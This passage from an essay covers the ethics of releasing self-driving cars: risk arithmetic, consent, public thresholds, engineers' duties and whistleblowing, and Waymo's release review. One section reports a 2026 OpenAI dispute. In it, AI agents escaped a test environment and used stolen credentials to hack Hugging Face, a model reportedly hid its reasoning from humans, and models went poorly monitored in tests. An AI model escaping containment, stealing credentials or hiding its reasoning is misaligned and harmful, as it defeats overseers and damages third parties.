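
This is positive only if p is greater than 2,000/2,400, or about 83 per cent. The possible loss is five times the possible gain, so the odds of success have to be better than five to one. Even if a developer is 80 per cent sure that its car is safer, releasing it would, on these figures, cause an average of 80 extra deaths a year.

Faster learning reduces how confident a developer must be that the first version is good before releasing it early. Suppose that early release teaches developers enough to save another 1,000 lives in later years, whether or not the first version is good. The confidence needed then falls to 42 per cent. If the learning saves those lives only when the first version is good, because a bad one ends the programme, the developer needs 59 per cent. If a bad first version also causes a backlash that delays safer cars and leads to 3,000 more deaths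 in later years, the figure rises to 78 per cent. Learning can therefore justify a fairly risky release, but only if the programme can continue after a bad first version.

In this example, a bad system would cause about 500 deaths a month, compared with 333 under human drivers. If a regulator withdrew it after one month, it would have caused about 167 extra deaths, and the release would need only 29 per cent confidence. But taking a tenth of the nation's cars off the road would strand millions of people, so a regulator may well hesitate.

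Starting with a small fleet, which is easier to stop, lets the developer learn about the system's safety before expanding. Suppose the fleet does a hundredth of the planned driving. The smaller scale does not by itself change the 83 per cent confidence needed, because the possible gain and loss shrink in the same proportion, to 4 lives and 20. Over a year, human drivers would cause an average of 40 deaths in that much traffic, a good system 36 and a bad one 60. If the developer withdraws the system after 48 deaths or more, and otherwise releases it in full for a year, a good system would fail this test about 3 per cent of the time and a bad one would pass about 5 per cent of the time. The plan would then save lives on average if the developer began with more than 23 per cent confidence that the system is good.

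| Plan | Lives saved if the system is good | Lives lost if the system is bad | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release for a year | 400 | 2,000 | 83% |
| Same, with 1,000 later lives saved by learning in either case | 1,400 | 1,000 | 42% |
| Same, with learning only if the system is good | 1,400 | 2,000 | 59% |
| Same, with a backlash that costs 3,000 later lives if it is bad | 1,400 | 5,000 | 78% |
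| Full release, but withdrawal of a bad system after a month | 400 | 167 | 29% |
| A year with a small fleet, then full release if it passes | 391 | 118 | 23% |

If the system is good, starting with a small fleet saves 396 fewer lives in the first year than a full release would have. Even the small fleet has to do a thousandth of the country's driving, which at current US death rates is about 3.3 billion miles, or 12 times Waymo's driverless total. Over Waymo's actual distance, a good system in this example would cause about three deaths and a bad one about five, which is far too close to tell them apart. A regulator supervising a real pilot therefore has to rely on injuries and near misses, and assume that they are a decent guide to deaths.

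### Who bears the risk

All these calculations give every life equal weight, regardless of who loses it. When they include learning, a release can have a positive expected value even though it is likely to kill more people in the first year than it saves. Koopman and Widen describe this as a transfer of risk between present and future road users and call it ethically controversial. They also ask how much to discount future benefits that may never arrive. If the 1,000 later lives in the example have only an even chance of being saved, they count as 500, and the confidence needed rises from 42 to 62.5 per cent.

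A defender of early release can answer that present road users gain on average if the car is already safer than the driving it replaces, and that they make a sacrifice only if the release relies on later learning. Even then, the defender can add, most of them will still be using the roads in ten years and will share in the benefit. The Ethics Commission makes a similar point about vaccination when it discusses how to program a car for crashes. Compulsory vaccination harms a few people, but it is in everyone's interest beforehand, because it lowers everyone's risk and nobody knows who will be harmed. The comparison works less well for a car that raises everyone's risk now in order to lower it later, because a 90-year-old pedestrian is less likely than a child to live long enough to benefit.

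Some people may also face more danger even when total deaths fall straight away. The 400 lives saved in the example could consist of 500 fewer deaths among car occupants and 100 more among pedestrians. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that a fall in overall deaths may be unethical if it harms another group, as when fewer people die in vehicles but more cyclists do. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines affluent passengers riding in robotaxis that never kill them but triple the number of pedestrian deaths. The US had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so total road deaths would fall from about 40,000 to about 22,600, but pedestrians who could not afford the rides would face three times the danger.

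Companies have some choice about who bears the risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares driving software that balances the risks of all road users with software that considers risk only from the automated car's point of view. The balanced software reduced overall traffic risk the most. It put its own car at slightly higher risk to benefit others, which is consistent with how people drive. A company that finds its cars endangering pedestrians may therefore be able to shift some of the risk back to the passengers, and should not assume that saving lives overall requires the extra deaths.

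But the company has to notice the shift first, and a pilot program may not reveal it. Human drivers in place of the small fleet described above would have killed seven or eight pedestrians in a year. A shift that led to 100 extra pedestrian deaths at full scale would add only one in the small fleet. To catch it early, the company has to track pedestrian injuries and close calls separately from the total.

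A good average can also conceal deaths that the company could easily have prevented. In Koopman's most extreme thought experiment, US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children in marked school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. He doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to show that people could reasonably object to a system that saves 30,000 lives a year.

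A company that discovers such a pattern can usually pause the cars while it fixes the fault, instead of leaving them on the road or withdrawing them for good and losing those 30,000 lives. In the worked example, a good system saves 400 lives a year, so grounding it for a week leads to about eight more deaths. If a week is enough to fix the fault, the pause is worthwhile whenever the fix will prevent more than eight deaths, and someone who cares only about the total number of deaths should support it. If the fix takes five years, waiting leads to 2,000 more deaths, and the objection does conflict with minimising the total.

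### Meeting several conditions at once

Koopman and Widen conclude that a positive risk balance is not enough to make a car acceptably safe, and that it must meet several other conditions as well. The car must avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. It should hardly ever drive in a way that would count as negligence in a person, and the developer should conform to the industry's own safety standards. Regulators must be satisfied with each specific behaviour, such as how the car handles stop signs. The company must also address ethical concerns such as openness about crashes. Koopman's later essay adds that the service should not increase deaths per head of population by drawing people away from safer buses and trains.

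Each condition works as a threshold. Koopman borrows this idea from Herbert Simon's concept of satisficing, in which a decision-maker looks for an option that is good enough on every requirement rather than the best possible on any of them. Once a car is no worse than human drivers on average, there is no reason to delay its release to improve that measure further. But a very low death rate cannot make up for failing another condition. Koopman objects to combining everything into one weighted score because somebody would have to decide how many passenger deaths equal one pedestrian death, and greater safety for one group could then offset reduced safety for another.

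These conditions could forbid a release that saves lives. A car that prevents 500 occupant deaths a year but causes 100 more pedestrian deaths would fail the condition on risk transfer, even though releasing it would save a net 400 lives a year. Koopman concedes in a note that an acceptable release may at first save "not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other conditions, and he expects the companies to improve the totals over time.

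Much of his case for accepting that loss rests on a prediction about the public. He expects people to turn against a technology that kills children in school zones, whatever the statistics, and companies that ignore this to lose the trust they need. If he is right, the conditions may save lives in the long run, for the same reason that Kalra worried about a backlash. But this defence gives no reason to protect a group the public does not care about. Another argument is that it is unfair for people to bear the harm when they get none of the benefit. This argument does not depend on public opinion, but anyone who makes it has to accept that more people will sometimes die as a result.

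Some of the conditions are easier to defend because they provide evidence about the car's safety. No one can measure a new car's death rate before release, but a tester can check whether it stops at red lights, and an auditor can check whether the developer followed the relevant standard. A car that fails such a check is less likely to have a positive risk balance, so refusing to release it may not cause any additional deaths.

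The condition on risk transfer is harder to apply. Koopman rules out a "substantive" increase in risk to an identifiable group. A ban on any increase would be almost impossible to meet, because road users can be divided into groups in countless ways and some group will do worse by chance. Someone therefore has to decide how large an increase is substantive, which brings back some of the weighing that thresholds were meant to avoid.

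### Consent and experiments on society

A passenger chooses to get into a robotaxi, but the people it passes have no such choice. In a textbook first published in 1983, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of experiment on society. They proposed that it should require informed consent, as medical trials do.

The philosopher van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, agrees that releasing a new technology is an experiment but finds individual consent unworkable. A developer could hardly identify everyone the technology might affect. Even if it could, each of them would have a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. The information that a rational person would need may also not exist yet. (Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to newly qualified human drivers either.)

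Van de Poel counts a technology as experimental if there is too little experience of its use to judge its benefits and risks. He began with the four usual principles of medical ethics, which are to avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just. He then compared them with three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted the results into 16 conditions.

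Seven of the conditions concern harm. The developer must first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, which for a robotaxi means simulation, track tests and supervised driving. After release, someone must monitor the results while protecting privacy, and must be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. The people running the experiment should contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, scale up deliberately, avoid locking society into the technology, and leave society able to cope with surprises.

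A robotaxi launch can do well on most of these. The company runs the fleet itself and can take the cars off the road, which is much harder for a manufacturer that has sold them to the public. It can also begin with a speed limit or a few cars, as Nuro and Motional did. Coping with surprises is harder, because a single power cut can affect the whole fleet at once.

A robotaxi service becomes harder to stop as it grows. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened to the public in 10 US cities by early 2026. If residents give up their own cars, or a city cuts bus routes because people use robotaxis instead, a shutdown will hurt far more than it would have in the first month. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* treats the possibility of stopping as one of the main reasons to approach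 a new technology as an experiment. But according to *Editors’ Overview*, the philosopher Kroes doubts that control keeps its usual meaning outside a laboratory. A robotaxi company controls its own cars, but not the cyclists, roadworks and other drivers they meet.

Two of Van de Poel's conditions specify that doing good requires a reasonable expectation of social benefits and a clear division of responsibilities. He deliberately does not require benefits to outweigh risks, because people running an experiment rarely know enough to calculate the balance. Rule 2 of the German Commission is stricter on this point. Waymo can cite its record as a reason to expect benefits from its own cars, while a new company has to rely on its tests. Responsibilities are less settled, and Koopman and Widen describe US law on who is responsible for a computer's negligent driving as far from clear.

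Four more conditions concern autonomy. The people involved must be informed about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body must approve it. This approval takes the place of individual consent. A state permit probably qualifies, although Koopman and Widen note that it is unresolved whether higher levels of government should be able to overrule a town that wants test cars kept away from its schools. A launch meets the withdrawal condition least well, because although passengers can take another taxi, pedestrians can avoid the cars only by staying off the streets where they drive.

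Democratic approval might also allow a majority to put all the danger on a few people. Van de Poel's last three conditions guard against this by requiring protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm. For a robotaxi company, this could mean keeping early cars away from schools at the end of the school day and setting aside money to compensate any pedestrian its cars injure in their first week.

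Van de Poel's conditions are prima facie obligations, meaning each applies unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. He warns against using them as a checklist. A launch that gives pedestrians no way to withdraw could therefore be acceptable if the other protections were good and the expected benefit large. Koopman considers a car unacceptable if it fails any single condition. Koopman's approach makes it harder for a company to argue for an exception. Van de Poel's seems better suited to cases where both release and delay will cost lives, provided that the company or regulator must publicly state its overriding reason.

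### How safe people want the cars to be

Elected bodies are unlikely to approve a car that voters consider dangerous, and surveys suggest that voters set a high standard. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) analysed answers from 1,745 Americans. They asked about half of the respondents how much safer than the average driver a ride-hailing company's self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11 per cent would accept a car that was 10 per cent safer, the threshold in RAND's permissive policy.

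People's opinions of their own driving explain part of this. The median respondent believed that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. To someone who believes that, a car slightly safer than the average driver seems less safe than driving themselves. The researchers asked the other half of the respondents about a human driver with a known safety record, and at the higher safety levels people were more willing to ride with the human than with an equally safe computer. If such answers predict behaviour, fewer people would use the first cars under an early release, so the cars would save fewer lives and provide less driving data to learn from.

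In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked people in China and South Korea to judge a range of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Some participants judged these as the risks of human-driven cars and others as those of self-driving cars. For the same share of people to accept the risk of death, the self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as the human-driven ones. In two further studies in the series, which presented the cars as equally safe, people were less accepting of the self-driving car's risk, and lower trust in the car explained this more than fear of it did.

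Regulators should be careful about turning such answers into a rule. Half of the Korean participants said they would accept no more than about one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, but the actual rate was 8.5. By that standard, ordinary driving would be unacceptable too. People evidently accept more risk than they say they would when they get something useful in return, and a survey about an unfamiliar technology may not measure that.

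Four to five times as safe means 75 to 80 per cent fewer deaths, close to the lower of the two strict thresholds in *The Enemy of Good*. The public therefore seems to want roughly the policy that Kalra and Groves expect to lead to more deaths. The disagreement matters more for a newcomer than for a company whose cars already have a record that good, though so far such records cover injuries better than deaths. The people in these surveys were judging cars whose safety the researchers had specified, and a company about to run its cars without a human supervisor for the first time cannot offer the public that certainty.

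## What an engineer owes the public

The engineers who tested a new car usually know better than anyone how incomplete the evidence for its safety is. Professional codes set out what they should do with that knowledge, but few people who write driving software could lose the right to work for ignoring one.

### What the codes require

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the US requires its members to put public safety first, work only in areas where they are competent, and include all relevant information in their reports. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. IEEE, the international society of electrical and computer engineers, requires its members to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public and to give honest estimates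 based on the available data. In Britain, the Engineering Council and the Royal Academy of Engineering ask engineers to draw attention to hazards, present evidence without bias, and challenge policies about which they have professional concerns.

Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, found that professional codes gave little specific guidance to designers of autonomous systems. They also thought the duty to put the public first was hard to apply when competent engineers disagree. The Association for Computing Machinery adopted a more specific code a year later. It requires computing professionals to report signs of risk and says they may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing, but warns that careless reports can also do harm. The code also says that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently in use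 or not deploy the system. A robotaxi company that monitors its fleet closely could probably meet that requirement.

An engineering society can expel a member who breaks its code, but engineers can usually work without belonging to one. US state licensing boards have more power because they can revoke a professional engineer's licence. But most states exempt engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products from licensing, and few software engineers hold a licence. The boards' national council introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019. Only 81 people had taken it when the council announced the decision. British institutions can strike a Chartered Engineer off the register, but engineers don't need to be registered to write driving software.

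For most of these engineers, the employment contract is therefore easier to enforce than any professional code, and it usually includes a duty of confidentiality. The NSPE code also imposes this duty but exempts disclosures that the law or the code itself authorises or requires.

### From a written doubt to a resignation

Suppose a robotaxi company plans to remove the supervisor from its cars on wet nights. In tests, the software has met 300 pedestrians crossing the road in those conditions and detected all of them. The draft safety case claims that it will miss fewer than one in 10,000. By the same arithmetic that applies to death-free miles, 300 successes can rule out only miss rates above about one in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting the company's claim would take about 30,000 crossings without a miss. (These figures are invented.)

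An engineer who doubts that a system is safe should first write the doubt down, with the date, the data and the test that would settle the question. Any doubt clear enough to put in writing is worth recording. The note takes about an hour to write. Some managers dislike such notes because a lawyer may later read them out in court.

The doubt also belongs in the safety case if it affects a claim made there. Here the engineer can replace "fewer than one in 10,000" with the rate the tests support. This may delay the launch and annoy colleagues who have worked towards it for years. But managers who see only the original figure will approve a risk they don't know about.

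If the company keeps the original figure, the engineer has good reason to refuse to sign. Believing that the document claims more than the tests show is reason enough, even if the engineer doesn't think the car is dangerous. Refusing can damage the engineer's career, and it may not stop the release. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* was launched in 1986, Allan McDonald of Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, refused to sign the launch approval. His superior signed instead, and seven astronauts died. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he told investigators what had happened, then reinstated him under pressure from Congress.

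Going over a manager's head becomes reasonable once the manager has heard the concern and rejected it without answering it. The main risk is damaging the relationship with that manager, who may also decide the engineer's next promotion. The engineer is more likely to succeed by offering a cheap remedy. For example, keeping the supervisor on wet nights until the data improve would cost the company far less than postponing the whole launch.

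An engineer should tell the regulator if senior managers know that a safety claim is unsupported and still intend to rely on it. The engineer needs records that an outsider can check, such as the test log and the page of the safety case that contradicts it. Colleagues may treat the report as a betrayal even where the law protects it.

Going public requires stronger evidence than warning the company or a regulator, because the engineer can't take a public warning back and may reveal trade secrets. A false alarm could also delay a car that would have saved lives. The engineer may be fired and sued. Going public is still sometimes the right choice, since a regulator may be slow or have no authority over the problem, and internal warnings can fail, as they did at Uber and Boeing.

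Resigning is the option that requires the least proof, because an engineer can leave when the work seems wrong without having to convince anyone else. But the engineer loses an income and all further access to the data, and resigning protects pedestrians only if it makes the company or someone outside it act.

These steps needn't always come in this order. If an engineer has just found that cars going out tonight ignore red lights, there is no time to wait for a review meeting.

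### De George's conditions for going public

The best-known argument about when an engineer must go public concerns the Ford Pinto, a small car from the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981), the philosopher Richard De George argued that Ford's engineers were not morally required to warn the public.

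In his view, engineers are experts on how likely a tank is to leak and what a safer one would cost, but they have no special expertise in how much safety buyers should pay for. Managers should decide that, within limits the government sets on the public's behalf. Borenstein and colleagues report that he still expected engineers to meet the safety standards of the time and believed customers had a right to know how safe a car was. But he did not think engineers should generally have to challenge managers' decisions, especially at the risk of their careers.

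De George did permit engineers to go public under three conditions:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The engineers have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. If their immediate superiors did nothing, the engineers have exhausted the other channels inside the company, up to the board of directors.

Going public becomes an obligation only if two further conditions hold:

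4. The engineer has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the engineer is right and the company is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

De George's last two conditions limit what an employee is morally obliged to do. An engineer who loses a career over a warning that nobody believes, or that comes too late, has sacrificed a great deal without preventing any harm. De George would admire an engineer who takes that risk but would not blame one who doesn't.

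His division of labour works only if the regulator does its part. No federal rule on fuel leaks in rear-end crashes applied to American cars until the 1977 model year, when the Pinto had already been on sale for six years. In 1971, an engineer could meet every federal standard without addressing this danger.

### What Ford knew about the Pinto

The popular account of the Ford Pinto comes largely from Mark Dowie's article *Pinto Madness*, which *Mother Jones* published in 1977. Dowie estimated that the car's design had caused between 500 and 900 deaths, and wrote that Ford had calculated it would be cheaper to let people burn than to fix the car. His evidence was a memo in which Ford valued each life at $200,000 and put the cost of 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles at $49.5 million. Ford estimated that preventing them would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles,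 or about $137 million.

The law professor Gary Schwartz examined the records in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) and rejected much of this. The memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers, and it covered all American cars and light trucks. Ford had written it for the federal safety regulator, which had supplied the value of a life. The regulator counted 27 deaths in Pintos that caught fire after rear-end crashes. In 1975 and 1976, Pintos made up 1.9 per cent of cars on the road and had 1.9 per cent of the fatal crashes that involved fire.

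The Pinto's fuel tank was still a weakness. The car did somewhat worse than comparable cars in the narrower category of fatal rear-end fires. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeal court described prototype crash tests in which the tank failed at about 21 miles per hour, and inexpensive changes that would have reduced the danger. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars in 1978. Schwartz's corrections remove the evidence that Ford put a price on its customers' deaths and chose to accept them, but the engineers did have a known fault to report.

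Even so, the fault was harder to recognise from inside the company than the popular account suggests. Dennis Gioia, who coordinated recalls at Ford in the early 1970s, later wrote that he had seen early reports of Pinto fires and voted against a recall, because there were only a few and they did not seem to form the kind of pattern he had learned to look for. The sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann concluded in 1999 that nobody at Ford had made a single, deliberate decision to sell a dangerous car. If they are right, De George's question about when to expose such a decision would not have helped most of the engineers, because they did not think they had seen one.

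### A stricter duty for designers of self-driving cars

Borenstein and colleagues reject De George's view that regulators should carry the main responsibility for correcting safety problems. Companies that wait for a regulator or a lawsuit to force a safer design will let people die in the meantime, and standards usually arrive after the technology.

They also distinguish the Pinto from a self-driving car. The Pinto's fault was in a single part, like the faults in General Motors' ignition switches and Takata's airbags. A self-driving car can fail because of how its parts interact with each other, with passengers and with other road users. Its designers therefore have to look for dangers that nobody has reported yet.

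The three base these duties on "The Rules", five principles for computing systems that Miller and other computer scientists, engineers and ethicists drew up. Under the first two, everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system is responsible for its foreseeable effects, and no one is less responsible because more people were involved. Users are responsible for what they knowingly do with the system. Designers must make a reasonable effort to consider the people and institutions around it. The fifth principle forbids deceiving users, and applies to people who build, promote or evaluate a system.

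The fifth rule could put an engineer in conflict with the company's advertising. After a driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot in May 2016, the company wrote that the data were "unequivocal" that Autopilot improved safety when drivers supervised it. Critics replied that drivers trusted it too much and stopped watching the road. Borenstein and colleagues accept that Tesla could defend its statements under The Rules, but argue that such crashes are a reason to keep more automated cars off the road until companies have tested them more thoroughly. Under this approach, an engineer who knows that a safety claim is based on little data has a duty to object to it, even if the marketing department wrote it.

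Above all, they demand that each company show, in monitored trials on test tracks, that its cars will not make the roads less safe. The trials should include human drivers and competing brands of automated car. They compare this testing to the trials that drug companies must complete, and want designers to insist on it even under pressure from management.

No company could meet this demand literally, because it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, more than any test track can provide. Designers can still insist on track trials of particular situations and on a clear account of what those trials leave unknown. But the paper doesn't say what designers should do when managers read that account and release the car anyway, which is the situation De George's conditions were meant to address.

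### When the problem is missing evidence

De George's conditions are easiest to apply when an engineer can point to a fault. In the wet-night example, nobody has found one, and the car has detected every pedestrian so far.

| Condition | Known defect | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Crash tests show the tank leaking | A missed pedestrian could die, but nobody knows how often that would happen |
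| Superiors told | They can accept or refuse a repair | They may agree that the data are thin and still approve the release |
| Internal channels exhausted | A refusal from the board ends the matter | The company can keep promising more tests after launch |
| Convincing documents | Test results show that the product is dangerous | Test results show only that the safety claim is unsupported |
| Going public will prevent harm | A recall fixes the fault | A delay helps only if the car is worse than the drivers it would replace |

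The fourth condition is easier to meet than it seems. The engineer does not need to know how dangerous the car is to prove that 300 test crossings do not support a claim of one miss in 10,000, and an impartial observer shown the tests and the claim would quickly agree.

De George's fifth condition is the hardest to meet. If the car is safer than human drivers, a public warning could lead to more deaths by delaying its release. An engineer can rarely have strong evidence either way, because the data that would provide it are missing. Applied strictly, De George's rule would therefore almost never oblige anyone to go public about an assurance gap, however large.

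The *Challenger* launch shows why that is too lenient. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, because cold seemed to stop the rubber seals in the boosters from closing properly. The forecast was far colder. The engineers had little data and could not prove that the seals would fail, and this lack of evidence counted in favour of launching. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said afterwards that NASA and his own managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by expecting the engineers to show that the launch was unsafe.

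In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis based the duty on complicity rather than on preventing harm. He pointed out that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they report, so a rule that depends on prevention excludes most of them. In his view, people must speak out if they justifiably and correctly believe that their work will otherwise contribute to serious wrongdoing by their organisation.

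This suits the wet-night case better. If the company uses the engineer's test results to support a safety case that it knows is overstated, and gives that safety case to a regulator, the engineer's work helps to mislead the people who have to judge the risk. That is wrong even if the car turns out to be safe. If the company instead states the true figure and the regulator accepts the risk, the engineer may disagree strongly but has much less reason to go public. Managers and regulators can then use the correct figure to make the decision that De George wanted to leave to them.

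### Speaking up, retaliation and the law

Little good data exists on how often engineers in particular stay silent. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries for a study published in 2003, and 34 of them had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as negative or as troublemakers.

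Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees named in the record as whistleblowers, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had resigned under duress or had seen their duties change significantly. The figure is probably too high for an ordinary safety concern, because the sample covers only fraud and leaves out quiet reports that companies dealt with promptly. It is still a reasonable guide to what an engineer risks by taking a serious dispute outside the company.

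Legal protection for whistleblowers depends on what they report and to whom. American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, and no general whistleblower law covers private companies. But federal law protects employees of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers who report a vehicle defect or a breach of safety rules to their employer or to the Department of Transportation. An engineer who complains that the company hasn't done enough tests may struggle to describe that as a defect.

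Since January 2026, a California law has protected employees of frontier AI developers who report certain dangers or violations, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's own requirements. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists or outside safety researchers.

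British and European law also protects some public disclosures. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. Workers who go public must meet further tests, some close to De George's, such as having already told the employer or having good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who go public if reports to the authorities have brought no appropriate action, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act.

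### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI showed how hard it can be for outsiders to tell a safety disclosure from a breach of confidence. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company had disclosed in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to hack Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

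OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that three researchers handled sensitive information outside company procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It later described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

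The *Wall Street Journal* reported more details, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* summarises. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The inquiry began after a September article about Astra, a new model whose design reportedly makes its reasoning less visible to humans. The security team asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt.

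In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source of the article, which they say undermined their own work. That work included trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that humans cannot monitor. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says she was told the reason was her access to an executive's email. She says the company had granted the access for recruiting, that she had asked for its removal, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

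Parts of both accounts could be true. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against staff whose views are inconvenient. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its policies on outside investigators while the Hugging Face investigation was under way, which makes an honest misunderstanding plausible. OpenAI also had good reason to worry about leaks, since an engineer there had recently been arrested for allegedly bugging a meeting room. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages, the rules as they stood that summer and the company's written reasons. Disappearing messages make this harder for both sides, because they also erase any evidence that might have cleared the researchers.

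Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. The researchers' own account doesn't quite fit that description, since they say they were working with outsiders as part of their jobs and do not claim to have exposed wrongdoing against the company's wishes. The difference could matter in court, because California's AI law protects reports to listed recipients, and neither METR nor Greenblatt is one.

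The lawmakers' letter, citing the *New York Times*, also says that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Constantin, the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the employees had identified a gap in the evidence and taken it to the right people, and the company decided that the schedule mattered more.

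Whatever the three researchers did, other staff now have to guess what they may discuss with an outside evaluator, and an engineer who is unsure will probably say less than the rules allow. In their letter, the three ask OpenAI to state clearly what staff may discuss. The company could do this without revealing secrets or admitting that the dismissals were wrong.

### Whether to stay

On 8 October, the day the researchers published their letter, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff at the leading AI companies to resign (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026). Bengio, whose work helped create modern AI, argues that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He also warns against motivated reasoning, and says he played down the risks of his own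 research for years because he loved doing it. He has an interest in the outcome, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and he asks readers to join efforts like it.

Bengio concedes that people who stay at AI companies have far more information and resources than the public. Someone has to notice that a model is poorly monitored before anyone can warn about it, and outside investigators need someone knowledgeable to talk to. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident depended partly on people like Korbak.

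Another argument for staying is that a less careful person would fill the vacancy. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel they must either leave and be replaced by less conscientious people, or continue and perhaps take part in enormous harm. The argument has some force, but an employee of almost any company could use it to justify almost any work. Those who rely on it should be able to name a decision that went differently because they were there.

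Benton left Anthropic in August to join METR, giving up his inside access but continuing to work on checking AI companies. He hopes to show that independent checks are possible, because he doubts there will be political will to restrain AI development while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing. Few people can take this route, and it works only as long as the companies let evaluators in.

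The choice is similar for the engineer with 300 wet-night crossings. Staying makes sense while managers still respond to the test results, for example by keeping the supervisor on wet nights or correcting the figure. Once the managers have refused both and submitted the original claim, the engineer has little influence left inside the company, at least on this release. But if the engineer then resigns without telling the regulator, the regulator will still be relying on the false figure.

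## How a company decides to release

An engineer's test results are a small part of what a company's leaders consider before they approve a release. They also weigh simulated crashes, cybersecurity, cars that stop in awkward places, and the work of the remote staff who advise cars when their software can't resolve a situation. In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that the industry has no agreed way to turn this evidence into a decision. Waymo and Aurora, which runs self-driving freight trucks in Texas, have both published accounts of how they decide.

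### Waymo's readiness review

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the review that Waymo holds before each new release of its driving system. Most of the twelve criteria concern how the car drives. Engineers simulate dangerous situations that other road users create, and compare the results with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. They predict how many collisions of each severity the car will have per million miles. They also check how often it breaks traffic rules or blocks the road, and how it behaves near pedestrians and cyclists. Other criteria cover the company's own work, such as whether staff have finished the hazard analyses and dealt with known bugs.

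Each method has an owner, who recommends a target and later reports how the new release performed against it. A steering committee of senior technical and business leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, the highest of the three levels, approves the targets before the evaluation and decides afterward whether to release. Setting the targets first prevents the company from choosing a pass mark that it already knows the release meets.

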